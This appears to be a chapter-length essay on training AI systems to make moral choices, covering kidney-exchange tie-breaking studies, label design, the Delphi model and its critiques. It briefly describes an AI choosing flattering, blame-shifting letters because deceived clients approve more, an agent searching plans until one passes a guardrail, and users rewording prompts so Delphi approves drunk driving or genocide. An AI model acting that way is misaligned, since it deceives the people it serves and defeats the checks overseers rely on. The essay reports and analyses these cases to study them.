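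Part of a selector's appeal is that its training treats each decision separately. Suppose a robot lifeguard is trained with rewards instead, gaining a point for each good decision and losing one for each bad decision. It could push ten swimmers into the water at once, which is one bad decision, and then rescue them one by one for a net gain of nine points. A selector would gain nothing this way, because its training data would label "leave them on the poolside" as the best option, and later rescues wouldn't change that label.

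A variant of the proposal is to ask a general-purpose predictor which action people will consider best in hindsight. This would not require a special collection of moral decisions, and people usually know more after an action than before it. However, the action may also have changed the people judging it.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but isn't medically compatible. A kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. If Ann's donor suits Bob and Bob's donor suits Ann, both patients get a transplant. In several countries, software searches for the set of swaps that gives kidneys to the most patients. Sometimes two sets tie, for example when Bob and Carl could each swap with Ann but her donor can give only one kidney.

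Committees usually set the priorities that break such ties. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn them from members of the public. They first asked 100 people online which attributes of a patient ought to count and which ought not. The most common answers for what ought to count were age (80 mentions), health-related behaviour such as diet (53), general health (44) and having dependents (18). The survey had given age as an example, which probably raised its total.

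The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each pair, making 8,092 choices.

Freedman and colleagues summarised these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a score. If two profiles have scores pᵢ and pⱼ, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

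P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

A program finds the scores whose predictions best fit the choices.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
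| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores predict how often people would choose a patient, not how much they value the patient's life. The top two scores imply that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, but this doesn't mean those people consider saving the first patient four times as important.

The matching software then runs twice. The first run ignores the profiles and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. The second picks the solution with the highest total score among those that help at least that many patients. The software therefore never gives up a transplant to favour a profile. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores to breaking ties because nobody in the survey had said whether, for example, two patients with one profile should come before three with another.

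In 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching, the software matched about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. Without the scores, patients had about the same chance of a match whatever their profile, but with them, patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using these scores in a real exchange, which would need to consult doctors, patients and policymakers.

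### How a majority becomes a rule

Suppose two patients have scores of 3 and 1. The model predicts that 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of people would choose the first patient. A selector that always returns the top option chooses that patient in every such tie, so the view of the other 25% never decides who gets a kidney. In a closer case from the survey, the scores predict that about 60% of people would save a heavy drinker of 30 over a light drinker of 70, both otherwise healthy. The software always picks the younger patient in a direct tie between them.

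Freedman and colleagues also tried replacing the scores with weights that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps, from 1 to 0.993. The matches hardly changed, even though the original top score was four times the next, while weights of 1 and 0.999, if they were Bradley-Terry scores, would predict an almost even split of opinion. The matches depended on the order of the profiles, and how strongly people agreed on that order made very little difference.

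Developers who select systems using ordinary accuracy tests will tend to turn majority choices into rules, whether or not they mean to. If two patients have scores of 3 and 1, a selector that always chooses the first agrees with a randomly chosen person 75% of the time. A selector that chooses the first patient at random in 75% of cases agrees only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), estimates a spread of preferences instead of a single set of scores. Whenever a patient and donor join the exchange, the software draws one set of preferences at random from this spread and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. It still finds matches for about 62% of patients. The recipients' average rank was typically 3.24, where 1 is the most preferred of the eight profiles, compared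 with 3.66 under fixed scores and 4.06 with no priorities.

This comparison favours the new method, because the ranks come from the same preferences that the method draws. But the simulations show that minority views can influence who gets a kidney without reducing the number of transplants, although a patient's priority then depends partly on chance. Some people would consider that fairer than a fixed rule and others would not, but the survey didn't include a question about it.

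Language models also tend to treat majority preferences as rules. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 14 kidney choices, 60 times each. People had picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people chose it much more often than the models did.

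Dickerson and colleagues then trained smaller models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. One of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58% to 77% accuracy on further choices by the same people, about the same as a simple decision tree. Models trained on data that included coin flips learned to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

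### Judging a fact and judging a violation

A label also depends on the question people were asked. Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs. To train a system to spot violations, a developer could ask people which dogs are large and let ordinary code apply the ban, or show people the rule and ask which dogs break it. Logically, the two methods should give the same labels.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with made-up rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or pieces of text. Twenty people said which features each item had, without seeing the rule. If a person found any of the three prohibited features, the researchers counted the item as a violation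 for that person. Another twenty saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs, but was sometimes much larger for individual items. The two groups' judgments differed significantly on 38% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

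The researchers ruled out several explanations for why the labels of people judging features differed from direct judgements. Those people might have lacked context, so the researchers told a further group, for example, that the question was whether a dog would suit a small indoor space. This group's labels still differed from the direct judgements. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

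Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. Say a person is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If the question is only about size, "large" is the better answer. But if wrongly accusing an owner seems twice as bad as missing a violation, the person should report a violation only when at least two-thirds sure, and so will let this dog stay. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but the results fit it.

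Models trained on the two kinds of labels differed in the same way. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested the models against people's direct judgements, those trained on feature labels were less accurate and more likely to report violations that people did not see. Using feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half the data. For the forum comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on direct judgements improved it by 5.5%.

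A moral selector could easily be harsh in the same way. Developers can cheaply collect labels for whether an action involves a lie or a broken promise, then write code that marks all such actions as wrong, including white lies that the people who labelled them would have excused. Asking people directly whether an action is wrong avoids this, but these judgements cost more to collect and carry over any prejudice in how people apply the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to judge the case as a whole.

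### Options that nobody chose

In the kidney surveys, people judged imaginary patients, so their labels contain no information about how a choice would have turned out. Labels based on real outcomes exist only for options that somebody chose. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail decisions. A court wants to know whether a defendant would miss the trial or commit another crime if released, but it can't find out if the judge keeps the defendant in jail.

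The missing cases aren't a random sample, because judges try to detain the riskiest defendants. Judges may also use information that the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this difficulty. Suppose judges release teenagers only when a parent comes to court to vouch for them, and nobody records who came. The released teenagers do well, and a system trained on the records learns to treat all teenagers as safe to release, even those nobody vouched for. Without strong assumptions about what the judges knew, the data can give only a range for how well a system would perform.

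*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a partial solution that Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2017. It works because courts assign bail cases to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of a similar group of 100. A system can pick the 20 of the lenient judge's 90 that it considers riskiest. Because the outcomes of all 90 are on record, researchers can then check whether the remaining 70 did better than the strict judge's 70.

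This still leaves the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. A model trained on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to such cases, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that its predictions for them may be wrong. One remedy is to use the experts' decisions as labels wherever the experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) applies this idea to a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where staff learn what happened only in cases they selected for investigation. Combining the staff's decisions with observed outcomes worked best in nearly all of the paper's simulations. But if the staff share a prejudice, the system will learn it from the decisions they agree on.

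The gap also affects testing, because the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). Everyday moral choices rarely offer anything like a lenient judge for comparison. A woman who gives up a job abroad to look after her father can say a year later whether she is glad she did, but not how the year abroad would have gone.

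### People who change their answers

Training on labels assumes that a person would give the same label again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session with a different layout. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants were at least 99% consistent on the three easy repeated pairs. On the three controversial ones, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer to each repeated pair every time.

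People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. They changed their minds most often when a model of their own preferences gave the two patients similar scores. This is awkward for anyone training a selector, because close calls are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people, each trained on all of a person's sessions, agreed on 73%. These figures probably understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from training each one on a single session. Even for a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule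 perfectly, models trained on different sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Predictions also became less accurate over time for people whose answers and models had been unstable.

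Keswani and colleagues found that some people simplified their decisions over the sessions, considering fewer attributes, while others changed erratically. The later answer seems the better one to learn from if the person has reconsidered, but it is the worse one if they were tired. A label records which patient the person chose but not why their choice changed, so a developer can't work out which answer to use by collecting more labels of the same kind. Averaging the answers would reduce the effect of tiredness, but it would also mix a view the person has abandoned with the one that replaced it.

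When a selector always returns the top option, a small change in the answers it learns from can reverse its decisions. Participants split 53% to 47% on one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs. If a few of them had answered differently that day, the majority could have favoured the other patient, and a selector trained on that majority would have given every such kidney to that patient.

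### Reasoning that a score leaves out

A system can predict many of a person's choices without reasoning as that person does. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices. Researchers commonly model such choices with a linear score, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results. Several participants awarded points in roughly this way, but half of the 20 used attributes in ways that a linear score can't express.

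One participant thought it mattered a great deal whether a patient had a child, but not whether the patient had one child or two, because losing a parent is terrible for any child. A linear score has to count the second child as much as the first. If it gives 5 points for each child and 1 point for each extra year of life, it will rank a patient with two children above a patient who has one child but would live four years longer. The participant considered these two patients equal as parents, so might well have chosen the one who would live longer.

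Other participants considered waiting time only when it approached the five to ten years that people typically survive on dialysis. Some cared about dependents only if the patient was young, so the weight of one attribute depended on another. Four of the 20 changed their view of an attribute while explaining it. One had said a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then decided it was a sign of quality of life. An ordinary survey would have recorded the choice but not the discussion that changed it.

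More flexible models, such as neural networks, can learn thresholds and combinations of attributes, but people can't easily inspect them. Two models that make the same choice for every surveyed pair may still give different answers for an unusual patient, so accuracy on ordinary cases gives limited assurance. For example, if a selector had learned "more children is better", the error would show up only with an unusual patient, such as one with nine children.

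With only 20 participants, the interviews can't show how common each way of reasoning is, and people's explanations may not describe how they actually decide. If the explanations are accurate, though, the interviews show what a linear score would get wrong. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

### Whether a selector is an agent

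A kidney selector's choice may change if a patient would gain 20 years of life instead of five, so in one sense it responds to outcomes, as an agent does. But it uses the 20 years as evidence about which patient people would choose, just as it uses the patient's drinking. Suppose the selector would name patient A, and a newspaper will attack the hospital for that choice, but the description doesn't mention this. The selector will still name A, because its input is the same.

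If somebody adds the newspaper to the description, the selector may well change its answer, because the people who labelled its examples might have changed theirs. The more fully the descriptions cover each option's effects, the more the selector will act as if it had the labellers' goals. If ordinary code also carries out each choice, as the museum's scaffold did with a language model's commands, the whole system is an agent. The selector inside it may still have no goal of its own, but its safety then depends on the labels and the options it receives.

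Labels given in hindsight can make such a system manipulative. Suppose a financial firm has lost a client's savings, and its software chooses between a letter that explains the mistake and one that flatters the client and blames the market. A month later, clients say whether the firm sent the right letter. If 60% of those who got the explanation say yes, compared with 80% of those who got the flattery, software that predicts these answers accurately will choose the flattery. It will do so without any intent to deceive, because the deceived clients approved more often. The firm could avoid this by asking people who received neither letter to compare the two, although they wouldn't know how the clients' affairs turned out.

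### Unfamiliar options and the people who supply them

A selector returns an option even when its training data contain nothing similar. The patients in Freedman and colleagues' main survey were all 30 or 70 years old. If a developer treated age as a continuous number and extended the trend, a newborn baby would outrank everyone else, although no participant had considered a baby. The selector will also return the least bad item from a list of terrible options, and the user won't be able to tell from the label "best" that the item is terrible.

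A selector's rare mistakes are more likely to affect its choice when the list of options is long, as happened with the agent that searched 1,000 plans for one that would pass a guardrail's check. If one option in 10,000 is harmful but the selector badly overrates it, a program that generates 10,000 options will produce one such option on average, and the selector will probably choose it.

Whoever writes the list of options has a good deal of control over the result. A hospital manager who wants to close a ward can offer a choice between closing it now and closing it next month. Whoever writes the descriptions also has influence. Freedman and colleagues deliberately left out race, which most people consider irrelevant to who should get a kidney, but they also left out dependents, which some participants had wanted to count.

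Even the order of the comparisons can decide the result. Suppose a selector compares patients two at a time and keeps the one most people prefer. A third of people rank three patients A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the selector starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three patients the same score, so the scores would not show that the preferences form a cycle.

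Choosing an option at random in proportion to the scores, to give minorities a say, creates another way to manipulate the result. With scores of 3 and 1, the first option has a 75% chance. If somebody lists the second option twice in slightly different words, the scores become 3, 1 and 1, and the first option's chance falls to 60%. This duplication does not affect a selector that always returns the top option.

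Control over the list can also make a selector safer. Ordinary code can remove forbidden options before they reach the selector, or replace the whole list with "ask a person" when opinion is divided. With a threshold of 70%, the choice between the heavy drinker of 30 and the light drinker of 70 would go to a committee, but the choice between the top two profiles would not. Referring divided cases to a person works only if the selector can identify them, and Dickerson and colleagues' trained models were poor at predicting when a person would rather flip a coin.

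## Delphi: a system trained to give moral verdicts

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021, gives a moral verdict on almost any action that a person can describe in a sentence, whereas the kidney selectors compared patients on a handful of attributes. It returned "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

Delphi fits the definition of an oracle closely. It outputs only a few words, and it learned from fixed labels, so its training did not depend on what readers did with its verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) calls it a descriptive model: it predicts what people judge to be right or wrong, whether or not those judgments are correct.

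The design follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 suggestion to present many moral cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgements. Jiang and colleagues preferred this to programming in principles, partly because the AI available to them was bad at applying abstract rules. Such rules can also conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and neither the rule against lying nor the rule against hurting people settles which matters more. The researchers also thought scientists alone shouldn't choose the moral principles for such a system.

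### Where the judgements came from

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million examples that Jiang and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets.

| Dataset | What it contains | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am" | 1,449,000 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
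| Scruples | Pairs of actions, with the less ethical one marked | 28,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts, marked as offensive or not | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short, clear-cut scenarios | 21,000 |

Many of the situations came from Reddit, especially the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Others came from the advice column Dear Abby. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, made the judgements. In the original datasets that recorded who these workers were, most were white, educated and American.

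People made far fewer than 1.7 million judgements, because software turned each one into several examples. In one case from Moral Stories, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. The same action appears again with the detail that he has failed a test, then with his aim of working off his frustration, and all three versions also appear as questions. With six forms per action, the 144,000 Moral Stories examples cover only 24,000 actions. The software also reversed rules of thumb to create false examples, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" from "it is kind to protect the feelings of others".

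Some labels came from writing instructions rather than from someone judging a case. Crowdworkers for Moral Stories were told to write one moral and one immoral action, and the labels record which was which. ETHICS deliberately excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The Norm Bank therefore contains a lot about everyday manners and relatively little of what people usually mean by a moral dilemma.

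### From a sentence to a verdict

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's T5-11B language model that some of them had helped to train further on common-sense questions. T5-11B has 11 billion adjustable numbers. The common-sense training matters because a moral verdict often depends on facts about the world. For example, a system can't judge whether it is all right to tell a child to touch a socket with a coin unless it has learned what electricity does. The researchers then trained the model on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours, using the same kind of supervised learning as the spam filter, with people's judgements as the labels.

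Delphi took questions in three formats. In the free-form format, a user described an action, and Delphi returned a class (good, bad, or discretionary, meaning that the choice is up to the person) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes-or-no format, the user entered a statement, and Delphi returned agreement or disagreement. For example, it answered "we should not pay women and men equally" with "no, we should". In the comparison format, the user entered two actions, and Delphi picked the more acceptable one.

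### Agreement with people's labels

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on examples they had held back from training. They compared it with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which they gave 30 labelled examples in its prompt. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Task | Delphi | GPT-3 | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
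| Bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |

Delphi's best-known accuracy figure, 92.8%, is the average of its scores on free-form answers (91.2%) and yes-or-no answers (94.3%). Three crowdworkers judged whether each worded answer was plausible, and the majority view counted. That is an easier standard than reproducing the original three-way label, which Delphi did about four times in five. GPT-3 scored 82.8% on the plausibility test.

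*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) added newer models to the comparison. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict people's moral judgements. But GPT-4 without examples scored lower than the much older GPT-3 did with 30, which suggests that part of the gap comes from not knowing how these crowdworkers used the labels. A person could reasonably call eating an apple either good or discretionary, and Delphi had about 1.4 million training examples from which to learn the crowdworkers' labelling habits. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how the far more capable models of 2026 would do.

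Delphi needed little of this training to do fairly well. A version trained on 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,400, reached 86.9%, compared with 93.2% for the full set. Much of the ability to tell approved from disapproved actions probably came from the language model's earlier training on ordinary text.

To test Delphi on unfamiliar situations, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 by adding details to simple actions. Mowing the lawn late at night is rude, for example, but fine for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, while GPT-3's best score was 75.4%. When an added detail shifted people's judgement, Delphi's output always shifted in the same direction, though the size of the shift matched in only 74.5% of cases. This is good evidence that Delphi had learned more than a list of forbidden verbs. However, the researchers chose the details themselves,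 so the test probably included few strange ones.

The researchers also tested Delphi for social bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output denied the right in 1.3% of cases. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%. Some of the denials may therefore describe how the world treats poor people rather than how it should, but the outputs alone aren't enough to tell which ones do.

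### Verdicts that flipped with the wording

Members of the public worded their questions less predictably than the researchers, and could get Delphi to approve of some harmful acts by adding a favorable reason. The Verge, in a report preserved by the AI Incident Database, found that Delphi condemned "drunk driving" but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". According to IFLScience's *Ethical AI Trained to Offer Moral Advice*, the question "should I commit genocide if it makes everybody happy?" got the answer "you should". AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* reports a user's discovery that wording could also make verdicts harsher, since Delphi called any action rude if "without apologizing" was added.

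Jiang and colleagues themselves reported similar failures. Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" as okay. The researchers suggest that cheerful phrases flip a verdict because they usually accompany good actions in the training data. People who write to an advice column may well mention that a plan would make everyone happy, but they don't ask about genocide, so the training examples did little to teach Delphi that the phrase can't excuse genocide.

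Some of the worst answers came from the comparison format. Dazed's *An ‘ethical’ AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reports that Delphi rated being straight or a white man "more morally acceptable" than being gay or a Black woman. The human rights test found no errors for sexual orientation, but it checked whether Delphi agreed with statements about equal rights, so it would have missed these prejudiced rankings.

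The developers responded within days by adding a disclaimer, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking a question. The comparison format disappeared from the website. Jiang and colleagues then selected 78,131 questions from the public, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and had at least three crowdworkers check Delphi's answer to each. They added the corrected answers to the training data and called the new version Delphi+.

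Delphi+ cut the error rate on the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%, with no loss of accuracy on the Norm Bank. With the "should" wording, the rate fell from 0.19% to 0.14%, a difference of about four statements out of 8,094. These results show progress on bias, but the rights statements contain no misleading phrases, so they can't show whether such phrases were less likely to make Delphi+ approve of drunk driving.

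Later language models still have this weakness to some degree. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), a study from the research organisation FAR AI, presented models with pairs of actions, and in half of the pairs one option was clearly better. It reports that models often changed their answers when the wording changed in ways that would seem irrelevant to a person.

### What agreement with held-out labels measures

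The held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, with the same kinds of situations and crowdworkers. High agreement therefore shows that Delphi can predict how those workers would label another situation of that kind. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out that the probability p(j | s) the model gives to a judgement j about a situation s at best matches the results of polling the same population about s at the time of the survey.

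The score is also an average over ordinary questions, while a user can search for wordings that Delphi misjudges. Suppose Delphi gives a bad verdict 7.2% of the time, and a user who wants approval for something wrong tries 20 wordings. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.928²⁰, or about 78%. Real errors aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower for a given action. But a system that is right more than nine times in ten can still be easy to manipulate, just as an agent that searches through 1,000 plans can find one that gets past a guardrail.

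The score also doesn't show why Delphi gave a particular verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that tests which mainly check whether a model matches human judgements may not assess the moral reasoning that real use requires. Delphi's drum verdicts illustrate the problem. Testing only noon and 12:30 would have suggested that Delphi was following some rule about lunchtime noise, but its verdict for 12:15 makes that hard to believe.

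Finally, measuring agreement with the labellers can't reveal an error they share. If most of them hold a prejudice, a model that reproduces it scores higher than one that doesn't.

### Does an average judgement have moral authority?

Talat and colleagues consider this last problem fundamental. Their critique first appeared as *A Word on Machine Ethics* in November 2021, a month after Delphi's release. They compare Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone could check those guesses by weighing the ox, but they argue that morality has no comparable answer to check against. Averages also tend to favour the status quo. For example, majorities in some parts of Europe hold hostile views of Roma people, and many people once accepted slavery. On this view, societies changed their minds through argument and dissent, and a system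 that outputs the average leaves no room for either.

Jiang and colleagues take no position on whether moral truths exist, and reply that their method doesn't depend on the answer. If moral truths do exist, averaging many judgements might approach them, as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If they don't, the average is still a first approximation to the morality that people have constructed.

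The marble analogy helps only if people's errors point in different directions. Suppose a jar holds 500 marbles and 1,000 people guess, each typically off by 100 in a random direction. The average will typically be off by about three. But if something about the jar also lowers everyone's guess by 80, the average will be about 80 too low, even if a million people guess. Prejudice is more like this shared error than the random ones. Jiang and colleagues accept much of this, so they want to add principles to the crowd's judgements, as Rawls himself later recommended.

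Talat and colleagues also argue that a diverse set of judgements contains contradictions, so it can't yield a coherent guide to conduct. Jiang and colleagues respond that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, a process called reflective equilibrium. This is a good defence of collecting conflicting judgements but a weaker defence of Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues concede doesn't resolve conflicts in the way those philosophers require.

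Another objection, from Talat and colleagues, is that Delphi's labels lump medical advice and religious rules together with morality. For example, Delphi output "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon. Jiang and colleagues replied in 2025 that recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That may justify including table manners, but it doesn't justify treating medical advice, such as an allergy warning, as a moral judgement.

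### Describing a norm and laying one down

Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi only describes people's moral views. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported such views from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgement ranks actions as better or worse, so a system that generates judgements can't avoid prescribing.

The survey comparison would be stronger if Delphi's output looked like a survey result. A survey might report that 80% of Americans disapprove of something, whereas Delphi outputs "it's wrong", with no percentage and no mention of who disapproves. The developers could have made it output "most of the crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong", which would be plainly descriptive. Scientist AI's designers make a similar change when they record a moral statement as something a particular person said.

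Even a carefully worded description can influence what it describes. Jiang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others try to avoid it. A widely read report of majority opinion could therefore strengthen the majority, much as a performative prediction helps make itself true. This doesn't make every opinion survey prescriptive, but a verdict's effect doesn't depend only on what the researchers intend.

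How other software uses Delphi's verdicts also matters. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues had a smaller language model, GPT-2, propose five possible next sentences for a story. Delphi scored each version of the story, and ordinary code kept one with a high score. People rated the finished stories between 12% and 30% higher on qualities such as care and fairness than stories from the best alternative method, and the writing was no worse. This result is useful, but the setup made a prediction of what crowdworkers approve of the standard for what the program writes, without any change to Delphi itself.

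Jiang and colleagues oppose using Delphi for advice. The website's disclaimer told visitors so, and their 2025 paper adds that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide everyday decisions. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions to an AI's moral verdicts depend on whether the verdict matches their own beliefs and on how they feel about AI in general. Both factors could limit the effect of a warning, but neither group of researchers tested whether warnings like Delphi's change how people treat a verdict. Researchers could test this by showing people the same verdicts with and without the disclaimer and comparing how much their own judgements change.

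A disclaimer also leaves open who is responsible for a harmful verdict. The crowdworkers judged other situations and have no control over how Delphi combines their answers, and Delphi itself can't be held to account. Talat and colleagues therefore call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy" and would prefer machines with specific safety features, like seat belts in a car, to machines that judge right and wrong. Jiang and colleagues think that rules and human supervision can't keep up with all the morally loaded decisions that software already makes, such as screening job applicants. Specific safety features work well against dangers that engineers can list in advance, but less well for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything. Delphi doesn't solve that problem either, because it approves of genocide if the question is worded cheerfully enough.

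### Adding explicit principles

In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues describe a system called Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's verdicts with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Given "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi alone output a neutral verdict. The hybrid system handles the same phrase in several steps:

- A language model rewords the phrase, and other software splits it into parts, here "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
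- Delphi judges the original phrase, the rewordings and the parts separately.
- Another model lists likely causes and effects of the action, and a program uses these to work out which of Gert's rules apply and what they imply.
- The program looks for judgements that contradict each other, discards some of them, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

The program uses a points system to decide which judgements to discard. Keeping a judgement earns 3 points if it is Delphi's verdict on the whole phrase or on a rewording of it, and 1 point if it concerns part of the phrase or comes from a rule. Each contradictory pair earns 1 point unless the program keeps both judgements. For example, suppose the neutral verdict on the original phrase contradicts the verdicts on two rewordings and the judgements from two rules, all of which the program keeps. Discarding the neutral verdict loses 3 points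 and gains 4, so the program discards it. The final verdict on the genocide phrase was negative.

A person can inspect all the judgements that went into the result and change a rule that seems wrong. With Delphi alone, developers can only add more examples and hope the verdict changes.

Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on difficult, morally charged questions from Delphi's public users. It was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on these and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The gain was modest, and it required the researchers to choose a set of principles, which they had originally hoped to avoid. They say they chose Gert's rules as a demonstration, not an endorsement, and that other rules could replace them.

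The test can't show whether the principles corrected the crowd's prejudices, because the crowd also supplied the answer key. Five crowdworkers judged each difficult question, and the majority view counted as correct. If one of Gert's rules had led the hybrid to reject a prejudice that most of the five shared, its answer would have been marked wrong.

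## Chatbots as moral advisers

Delphi gave verdicts of a few words, and its makers told people not to rely on them. General-purpose chatbots write paragraphs of moral advice for anyone who asks. They give reasons as well as verdicts, and readers can judge those reasons for themselves, but the reasons can also make bad advice more convincing.

### How people rate the advice

In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 people ten pairs of answers about whether and why an action was wrong. University students wrote one answer in each pair, and GPT-4 wrote the other. According to *The Psychologist*, people tended to rate GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to GPT-4's writing style.

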